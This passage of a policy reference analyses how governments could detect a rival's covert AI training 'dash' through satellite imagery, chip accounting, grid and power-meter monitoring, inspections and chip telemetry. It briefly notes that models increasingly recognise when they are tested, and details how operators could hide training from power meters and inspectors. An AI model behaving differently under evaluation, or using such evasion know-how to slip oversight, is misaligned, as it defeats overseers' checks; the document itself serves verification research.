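American data centres leave a long paper trail. Their diesel generators normally require air-quality permits, which list their number and capacity, and the permit applications may include blueprints and show planned buildings. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements provide more information. These documents can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. Epoch's Omaha entry draws on regulatory filings, whereas its entry for Horinger, in China, depends on images, company disclosures and inferences about which chips Huawei had available. Substations, one of the three distinguishing features, are also harder to recognise in China because they are often indoors.

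Even so, a good deal of information about China's commercial data centres is public. A local government announced the completion filing for another Horinger building, and Epoch used a published occupancy rate to estimate how many of the campus's racks were full. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of AI data centres across the country. Picking out the important ones takes work, though, since China had 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" in 2023, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025).

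Researchers disagree about whether satellite images can identify AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centres from other kinds, and may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Epoch is more optimistic because AI chips need so much cooling. At Horinger, it found the cooling capacity expected for AI in only two of the three construction zones. Cooling on that scale is useful evidence of densely packed, high-power chips.

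The difference in public records probably gives China earlier warning of American construction than the United States gets of Chinese construction. This advantage applies mainly to sites that a government is willing to disclose. Either country could keep the paperwork for a military project secret, which would force its rival to rely more on imagery and informants.

### Which methods work at which size

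Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection weakens as a facility gets smaller. Their estimates assume at first that nobody is trying to hide it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Visible from above | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good, and concealment would be difficult |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Mostly good |
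| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Much poorer |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far bigger building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents is common.

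The limit of 10,000 comes largely from one test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix a boundary, and the sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below the limit.

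Each method requires different access. Satellites need no permission, which makes them the main tool for unilateral monitoring. Aircraft get a closer look but need access to the rival's airspace, and electricity records need the utility's cooperation. Permits and sales records may be public in one country and secret in another. Informants can sometimes provide information that the other methods can't reach, although a smaller facility employs fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that fail for different reasons. If images and electricity records each missed 30% of sites independently, the two together would miss only 9%. But both work less well as a facility shrinks, so they would tend to miss the same small sites, and together they would miss more than 9%.

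*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that satellite pictures and open sources are especially useful when inspectors can visit suspicious places. It also proposes searching the records of companies that supply the many specialised components data centres need besides chips. Customers order this equipment before installing it, so the records might reveal a data centre earlier than a photograph could. A rival would need the suppliers' cooperation or an inside source to get the records.

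When they allow for deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can no longer rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They don't attach probabilities to either judgement.

Analysts can already detect underground excavation with geophysical methods, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) write in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater sites would also be hard to detect once running. These sites would be much easier to detect during construction, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables. Maintenance could also reveal them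 later, because many of the faults that interrupt training need repair by hand. On land, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day training run, about one every three hours. For both underground and underwater sites, the best chance of timely warning comes before the computing starts. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely means of evasion than underground or disguised ones.

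### Counting the chips

A government can also start from the number of chips produced and try to trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips have been produced worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, who include smaller known companies as well as unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips with no known owner.

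They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which is generous. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. So chip accounting alone would allow a secret site almost as big as the biggest public one. Such a site would draw about a gigawatt, and satellites would very probably reveal it. The accounting is more useful for limiting the total a state could have hidden across all its sites, while satellite images limit how much of that could be in one place.

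The million is also the difference between two large estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch infers its totals, measured in H100-equivalents, from financial reports and analysts' estimates. If total production were 5% higher than estimated, another million would be missing. Because an accounting error could produce such a gap, a state could hardly accuse a rival of hiding chips on that basis.

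Epoch can name the owner of 78% of chips but has located sites for only about 46% of the world's computing, so very roughly a third of the total has a known owner but no known address in Epoch's database. Most of it is presumably in ordinary data centres that Epoch hasn't yet catalogued. For a state planning a dash, these chips could matter more than the missing million chips, since a large company's unlisted sites may hold far more computing than any secret stockpile.

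Chip records can be slow as well. Companies generally publish accounts every quarter, and Epoch assumes about one quarter between a chip's sale and its first use, so a suspicious purchase might become apparent at about the time the chips come into use. Tracking chips at the factory would be quicker, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible because so few companies make advanced AI chips, their memory and the machines used to manufacture them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those already in circulation when tracking began.

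### Finding a site eventually and finding it in time

Most of the figures above concern whether a site can be found, not how quickly. These include Koopmanschap and Barten's size limits, the classifier's perfect score for large sites and Epoch's coverage. A government that can recognise any large data centre still needs time to examine them all. If a team examined ten of China's 633 large data centres a week, one pass would take 63 weeks, and the team would reach the site that mattered after about seven months on average. At fifty a week, the average would fall to about six weeks.

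The detection formula used earlier can include both quantities. Let q be the share of sites that ever give a recognisable sign, and m the average number of months it takes to find one of those sites once it is recognisable. If the site becomes recognisable B months before a dash of L months begins, and the response takes R months, the chance of acting in time is

P = q × [1 − exp(−(B + L − R)/m)]

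as long as B + L is greater than R. The table applies this to a three-month dash, with a six-week response and an m of six months. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a rival would treat the discovery of the site as sufficient reason to act.

| Site | Recognisable before the dash | If every site gives a sign | If 90% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre already running, dash begins unannounced | 0 months | 22% | 20% | 11% |
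| Converted factory, recognisable from the first day | 4 months | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| New building, recognisable once it has a roof | 5 months | 66% | 60% | 33% |
| New campus, recognisable from land clearing | 20 months | 97% | 87% | 49% |

Long construction almost guarantees timely discovery if every site gives a recognisable sign. If half of the sites never do, the chance of timely discovery can't exceed 50%, however long construction takes. More pictures and more analysts would reduce m, the typical time needed to find a site that gives a sign, but raising q, the share of sites that give one, takes better sensors, informants or inspections.

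None of these studies measures m for a site that somebody was trying to hide. Trackers could at least estimate m for ordinary sites by recording both the day they first noticed each site and the day its builders cleared the land.

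## Power meters and chip telemetry

Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but not how heavily the chips inside are used. An electricity meter can show that within seconds, and AI chips can report their own location and activity. Either source could be much faster than imagery, but the data is hard to get because the meters and chips that matter most to a government are on its rival's territory.

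### What a small cluster adds to the grid

Developers usually train a large model in one building because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Distributed training splits the work among smaller clusters, or "islands", that each train their own copy of the model and exchange updates with the others only occasionally. An evader could use this method to spread a training run across sites too small for satellites to find. Dan Parshall's November 2026 study, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether data from the electricity grid would reveal these sites.

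The smallest island in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each chip accounts for about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server. Cooling adds roughly 60%, so the island draws about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so an island would be very hard to hide on a residential meter. It would be less conspicuous at a commercial address, since about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

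An island's operating hours are more distinctive than its size. Most businesses use far less power at night, and their average load is typically about half their peak. An island runs day and night, so its average stays close to its peak. Parshall looked at meter data from 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, and only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the national share may differ. An evader could switch the chips off at night to imitate an office, but would then need twice as many islands to do the same work.

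It would be easier to put the island behind the meter of a larger host, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice an island drawing less than a fifth of its host's average load. That assumption gives the 235,000 possible American hosts mentioned earlier.

### What the meter tests found

Parshall simulated a hidden island by adding power traces from logged training jobs to real recordings from the electricity networks of Caltech and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Nobody has tested whether a utility would notice a real one. The chips in an island switch between heavier and lighter work at the same time, so its power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, which took 10 to 16 seconds in the logged jobs.

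The detector's performance depended on the wiring. Commercial supplies have three phases. When the island drew from only one, the detector detected the island's pulse in every hour tested, both at a building's main meter and at a meter serving part of the Caltech campus. When the island drew evenly from all three, ordinary changes in load usually hid the pulse. A second detector monitored the load for the jump when an island switched on. It detected at least 98% of these jumps at the building's main meter, however the island was wired, but fewer than a quarter at the campus meter if the island used all three phases.

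These signals arrive within minutes or an hour, but so do false alarms. Parshall set the pulse detector to raise about one false alarm a day on each feeder, a line that carries power from a local substation towards customers. The United States has some 200,000 feeders, so that rate would produce about six million false alarms a month. The study leaves open whether better methods could reduce that number enough. Ordinary commercial meters record consumption only every 15 minutes or every hour, too slowly to show the pulse. Parshall discloses that an AI model largely wrote the appendices containing the meter tests.

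Parshall also tried a much simpler screen on 804 ordinary meters. It flagged a meter if monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The screen missed 17–26% of simulated islands (weighted to match American customers) where the host used one to five times as much power as the island. Better analysis could probably reduce the misses, but the delay matters more here, because a three-month training run would end three months before the screen flagged anything.

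Utilities have long searched for hidden loads, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines, and their experience suggests that investigation is slow. Parshall cites a Russian report that finding an illegal mine takes several weeks to several months. Before it installed smart meters, the British Columbia utility BC Hydro caught perhaps a tenth of the cannabis farms stealing its power each year. It later cut the theft by more than 80%, but that took several years. The theft also left a gap between the power BC Hydro supplied and the power it billed for, which would not appear if an evader paid for power through a host's meter.

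### Random inspections

If meter data can't pick out an island behind a large host, inspectors can visit possible hosts at random. The two-year run of 10²⁶ operations discussed earlier needs about 130 islands of 16 chips. Suppose that inspectors visit k of the N possible hosts, never returning to the same one, and that S of the hosts hold islands. The chance that every island escapes is about

(1 − k/N)^S

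For a 95% chance of finding at least one island, this has to equal 5%, which gives

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)) = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 5,400

or about 2,700 visits a year. Inspectors need to see only 2.3% of the hosts because the evader has to keep all 130 islands hidden, while one discovery exposes the run. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

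A state attempting a dash would want to finish in less than two years. To finish the same run sooner, it needs more chips working at once and therefore more hosts. The table applies Parshall's formula to shorter runs. This extension is this reference's own, and it assumes that halving the time exactly doubles the number of islands. The last column shows the inspection rate needed for a 95% chance of finding an island at least six weeks before the run ends.

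| Length of run | Islands | Visits during the run | Visits a year | Visits a year, leaving six weeks to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 130 | 5,400 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 12 months | 260 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 3,100 |
| 3 months | 1,040 | 680 | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 months | 1,560 | 450 | 2,700 | 10,800 |

The yearly rate barely changes because inspectors have less time but more islands to find. That is reassuring only if a discovery on the last day still counts. A government that needs six weeks to respond must find an island in the first half of a three-month run, so its inspectors must work twice as fast, or four times as fast for a two-month run. Six weeks could be optimistic for a run spread over a thousand sites, because finding one island might not lead investigators to the others quickly.

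Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer islands that inspectors could find. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 islands over two years, so catching it takes about nine times as many inspections.

The 2,700 figure also assumes, in the inspectors' favour, that they know how large the islands are and always recognise one when they visit its host. If they don't know the size, they need about 6,700 visits a year. If they overlook the island half the time, the basic figure doubles, and if meter screening also performs no better than the simple six-month test, it roughly quadruples. Parshall mentions another risk to the evader that the formula leaves out. Each island needs hands-on repairs about once a year, so technicians, electricians or the host's own staff might notice something odd and tell someone.

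### Telling training from inference

Grid monitoring is for finding undeclared sites, but inspectors could also put a meter on a known data centre to check whether it is training a model or only serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, October 2026) tests this approach on simulated data. In its model of a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference handles a changing mix of requests and has no such rhythm.

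The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a detector tuned to one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues use a sonar technique that tracks a slowly changing tone through noise. The technique needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In simulations, five minutes of data was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training.

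They then simulated eight ways to hide training. Seven hardly helped. The eighth varies the amount of computing between pauses so widely that the rhythm almost disappears, and its most effective version hid 73% of five-minute windows. Watching for longer, the test still flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Waiting beyond a day would add little, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would probably never flag them.

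A careful evader may be able to escape detection more often than the 13% average, which covers rhythms between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second. The detector did worst between about 0.9 and 1.3, and an operator who knew this could try to choose a rhythm in that range. If nearly all the escapes came from that range, the chance of escaping there would be roughly one in three.

Hiding takes more computing, though. In a small training experiment, this version needed 93% more to reach the same result. If the same held for a frontier model, a three-month run would take almost six months on the same chips, giving the rival almost three more months.

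Even at the pessimistic escape rate, a rival with such a meter would notice two-thirds of three-month training runs within a day. If it could respond in six weeks, it would stop about two-thirds of all such runs, compared with only 22% for the rival in the earlier examples.

These odds depend on simulations. Measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference, which they have not checked against real traces. The meter also detects training only through a rhythm in power use, so large batches of routine inference might trigger a false alarm, and training without synchronised steps could go undetected. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, although inspectors could respond by metering the battery.

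The rhythm also doesn't show how large a training run is, which matters if an agreement allows small ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation a given power reading allows. Kimpson and colleagues consider total energy use only a weak limit on an operator who is trying to cheat.

Researchers have tested sensors closer to the chips on real hardware. In work that Kimpson and colleagues cite, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a stricter check, comparing the current with the pattern expected from the operator's declared work. This check should be harder to fool, because hidden work has to resemble the declared job rather than just look different from training. But inspectors would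 need access to the servers, which an operator is less likely to grant than access to the building's power supply.

### What the chips can report

Chips can also transmit data about themselves. In a location check, a computer at a known place sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away it can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. Networks add delays, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved. Engineers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

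A location check can catch smuggling, but it would miss a company that switched chips from serving customers to a secret research programme in the same building. Detecting that requires usage reports. Counters on a chip can record its power, memory use and activity every second. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used such records to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. When operators disguised the work, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

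Nvidia already has software that does some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as an optional tool that lets data centre operators monitor their chips' location, power use and temperature. In early December 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

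The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would have 180 days to equip the chips covered by the act with a way to verify their location. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place, or if somebody diverted or tampered with it. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them.

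Supporters hoped to attach the act to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was still only a candidate for the Senate's version. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December backed a slate of bills that would restrict chip sales to China and that committee members wanted in the final package.

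Even if Congress passed the act, it would reveal only part of what a rival needs to know, because it covers only chips bound for export or changing hands abroad. It would give China no information about chips in American data centres, and the United States none about the chips Huawei makes for China. The act also would not stop a diverted chip from working. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a "kill switch" or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area.

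It is unclear how often chips would have to report, or how long it would take to trace one that went silent. A silent chip may have broken down, lost its network connection or gone into storage. Electricity companies deal with the same problem when a meter stops communicating. CenterPoint, a Texas utility that Parshall describes, uses alarm windows of 24 hours for lost communication and 48 hours for suspected tampering. Only 50–60% of its field visits confirm a case. Investigating a chip may mean sending an official to a data centre abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the export control agency's resources "extremely constrained".

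Suppose chips reported weekly and officials needed three weeks to trace a missing batch. The government would then know within about a month. That is quick enough to notice a rival stockpiling chips over a year or more, but the delay would take up a third of a three-month dash.

### When a rival controls the sensor

A fast sensor does not give fast warning if a rival controls it. Parshall considers a government looking for private evaders on its own territory, where it can trust the grid data. A government running a dash itself could withhold or falsify those data. It could also avoid the grid by generating power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

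Chip telemetry depends on the operator's hardware and network connection. Kimpson and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by having inspectors install and own a power meter with seals that reveal tampering. The host can't easily falsify the meter's readings, but it can refuse the meter or later throw the inspectors out.

If a state disconnected the meters on the day its dash began, its rival would have a usable warning sign almost at once. The rival might spend two weeks ruling out a technical fault or an unrelated political quarrel, and would still have two and a half months of a three-month dash left. An agreement on meters could therefore provide warning even if the state broke it, but only at the data centres it covered.

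The table lists the delays for each method. The figure for random inspections assumes the two-year run described above. The investigation times for hidden power loads come from utilities' experience with illegal cryptocurrency mines.

| Method | Time to a first signal | Time to investigate it | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Days between images, often months before a site is recognisable | Weeks or longer | None |
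| Monthly electricity records | Six months with Parshall's simple screen | Several weeks to several months | Utility and host state |
| Fast readings on power lines | Minutes to an hour, with many false alarms | Several weeks to several months | Utility and host state |
| Random inspections | Eight months on average at 2,700 visits a year | The visit itself, if inspectors recognise the island | Host state |
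| Inspectors' own meter at a data centre | Minutes, or up to a day or more if the operator hides training | Unknown, probably requires a visit | Host state and operator |
| Usage reports from chips | Seconds | Unknown | Operator, whose hardware inspectors must trust |
| Location checks on chips | Milliseconds, plus the wait for the next check | Unknown, probably weeks if officials have to travel | Operator, and a host state that allows the checks |

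## What outside monitoring misses: research and work inside known data centres

A rival with no meter or sensor inside a data centre has to judge from outside what the chips there are doing. The hardest case to detect is a dash on chips that a known developer already runs, because the rival has to notice a change in how the chips are used instead of a new building.

### A dash on chips already running

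How much a developer gains by diverting chips depends on how it uses them now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that uses 66% of its computing to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The rest goes to misuse filters, other research and idle machines. If this developer cut off every customer, its computing for capability research would rise by only about 30%. The customers would notice within minutes, and foreign intelligence services would notice soon afterwards.

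The second example is a developer that has agreed to slow down and uses 20% of its computing for capability research and 51% to serve customers. Cutting off its customers and moving their share to research would give it about three and a half times as much research computing. This kind of slowdown therefore leaves more computing available for a later dash, although using it would disrupt far more customers.

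A partial diversion would be harder to recognise. Customers might see slower replies, tighter usage limits, higher prices or a delayed product, but the same things can happen when demand exceeds supply and companies ration computing. The building and its cooling plant would look the same, and if the chips were already busy, electricity use would hardly change.

The first developer could also dash without moving any chips. Two-thirds of its computing already goes to research, and it could let AI systems choose and run the experiments that people used to choose, without customers noticing. A meter that could tell training from inference might not reveal this change, because automated researchers read, reason and write code through inference, as customer services do. Dean and Larsen would separate the two uses of inference with internal logs recording the user, the data and the computing time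 for each job. Even with those logs, they find it hard to define capability research precisely.

The public figures are much coarser. Epoch AI estimates the computing used by five leading developers, but its totals combine research, training and inference. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rival can use such figures to estimate roughly how much computing a developer has, but not how quickly the work done with it can change. According to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about monthly. At that rate, their use would rise eightfold between one set of quarterly accounts and the next.

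A rival can watch people as well as machines. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to push frontier AI forward, few enough for an intelligence service to follow many of them. But once AI can do the research, a project will still need chips but far fewer experts, so there will be less hiring, travel and conversation to observe. Human sources and whistleblowers may still be the best way to learn what a project is for.

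### How few chips a new idea needs

Some research needs very little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the hardware. As noted earlier, about half of the innovations needed less capacity than eight H100s provide. On Parshall's figures, eight H100s with their cooling would draw about 13 kilowatts. Scher, who builds on Barnett's count, considers clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

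About half of the innovations also took fewer than roughly 10²¹ operations, about as many as training GPT-2 took. Eight H100s running at half their rated speed could perform that many in three days, so a small hidden cluster could complete about thirty such projects in three months. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed even fewer. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

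These counts leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and whatever closed companies have kept secret. Developers therefore used more computing than Barnett could count, though researchers short of chips might have managed with less. The hardware capacity required for new innovations has also roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, a tenth of the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably find, and would not reach 10,000 until about 2031.

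However, half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computing it then needed to reach the same result. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

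They could explain much more by extrapolating to the size of models in 2023, which gave a gain of about 3,400-fold. Two changes that matter more at larger scale accounted for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other, much more important, was the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. In their experiments, this move was worth about eightfold at one performance level and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, it was worth about 350-fold.

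The Transformer therefore supports both sides of the argument. Its inventors needed very few chips, but they could not have measured its full value without far more. A secret group with a small cluster would probably have promising ideas but no reliable way to rank them, and some of the best might look worse than existing methods in small tests. To rank its ideas reliably, the group would have to run bigger experiments, which Scher expects to be easier to detect.

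Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since then. It is unclear whether new ideas in reinforcement learning need large tests as much as the ideas they studied.

The need for large-scale tests helps monitors most when a group is trying to stay small. A known developer can run its larger tests in a data centre that already handles large jobs, where another would look ordinary from outside. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored machines for unfamiliar methods. This could expose a secret group that brought its discoveries to a large cluster, but a foreign government would need the developer's cooperation to review the code.

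### DeepSeek-R1: surprise without much secrecy

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model it released to the public. Before then, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the conventional view was that American companies had a decisive advantage, partly because they could afford huge amounts of computing. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to preserve that advantage.

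DeepSeek had already published evidence against that view. Its 2024 report on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, gave a training time of 2.788 million chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with 30.84 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's researchers say they used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. On that many chips, 2.788 million chip-hours takes about 57 days. The cluster was well below the size that satellites can reliably find, but DeepSeek's report had made the training time public.

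American officials also had a forecast of the timing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI briefed senior officials, including some at the National Security Council, before it released its first reasoning model. The company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek caught up five months later. The estimate was good, but the result was still a shock because people had expected a different competitor. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up, and called it a "jarring moment" for the US government as well.

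DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, according to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025). The big reaction came on Monday 27 January, when US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". So even after a public release, it took a week for people to widely recognise the model's importance.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Yet some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. They can't have learned much about R1 from an earlier model, but they knew that the company existed and was worth examining.

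An intelligence service can fail to collect evidence or fail to see its importance. For V3, a collection failure seems unlikely, because the company had published the key numbers. The missing step seems to have been the inference that a company this efficient might soon match the best American reasoning model. People who believed that chips were decisive had a reason to discount the numbers. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, quotes The Cipher Brief's suggestion that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning.

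There may also have been a collection failure in the case of R1 itself. Public sources don't show whether anyone in the US government knew before 20 January how good the model was. Most of what the agencies knew is classified, and officials who say they were surprised may not have read a warning they were sent.

Policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress that the first American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of its model because the government had no independent one. He proposed a dedicated technical team that could predict the abilities of unreleased models from research, code and other indirect signs.

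The release did not settle how DeepSeek had done it. The Cipher Brief reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether the company had used OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested "distillation", training one model on another's answers. Others doubted the published training figures. A rival that mostly copies will tend to stay behind the leader, whereas one with better methods of its own could overtake it. A government deciding whether to stop a dash would need to know which kind of rival it faced, without a released model to study.

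R1 was in most respects a favourable case for warning, because DeepSeek was a commercial company that published its methods and wanted attention. A state making a dash would not publish a technical report, and would not release the model until it suited the state to do so.

### Judging a model from outside

If a foreign intelligence service did obtain a developer's internal figures, it would still have to work out from them what the model can do, which even developers can't reliably predict.

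One figure worth stealing would be pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. But it misses everything the model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan gave two comparisons using OpenAI models and Anthropic's internal capability scale:

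| Models compared | Pre-training loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

An analyst with only the loss figures would have seen almost no difference between the first two models and would have ranked the second pair in the wrong order. Kaplan adds that a developer can, with almost no effort, make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model.

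The amount of computing used for training has the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that pre-training computing once made up 90–99% of the total and was a reasonable guide to ability. Developers now also improve models with distillation, AI-generated data and other methods that simple totals often leave out.

Obtaining the model itself would help, but tests can mislead. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models it tested could finish until the institute allowed them at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A foreign service that stopped each test earlier would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet put a firm upper limit on what a model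 can do.

The crucial question for a dash is how much a model speeds up research on its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't answer this and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Even that evidence may be ambiguous. METR, which had inside access, found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain how to combine it.

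That assessment took eleven weeks, with the company's help. A foreign government that took as long would have two weeks left of a three-month dash, even if it started on the first day. It could settle for a rougher answer than METR's, since it would only have to decide whether the danger justified acting. But it would have much less evidence, and Arnold expects that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

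### The price of waiting

Waiting for clearer evidence reduces false alarms but uses up warning time, and some dashes will never produce that evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance in any quarter that a rival is dashing. Analysts check for four outside signs, such as worse customer service or unusual chip rentals, and each check takes three weeks. Each sign appears in 80% of dashes, but also in 10% of quarters without a dash. The table covers 1,000 such quarters, including 10 with dashes, and assumes the signs are independent. The last column adds six weeks for a response.

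| Signs required before acting | Time needed | Dashes flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Shortest dash the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 weeks | 8 | 99 | 7% | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 6.4 | 10 | 39% | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 9 weeks | 5.1 | 1 | 84% | 15 weeks |
| 4 | 12 weeks | 4.1 | 0.1 | 98% | 18 weeks |

To stop a 13-week dash, the government has to act after the second sign, when the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. If it waits until it is 84% sure, it acts two weeks too late. Against a six-month dash, it could wait for all four signs and still have two months to spare, but it would dismiss more than half of real dashes because one of the signs never appeared.

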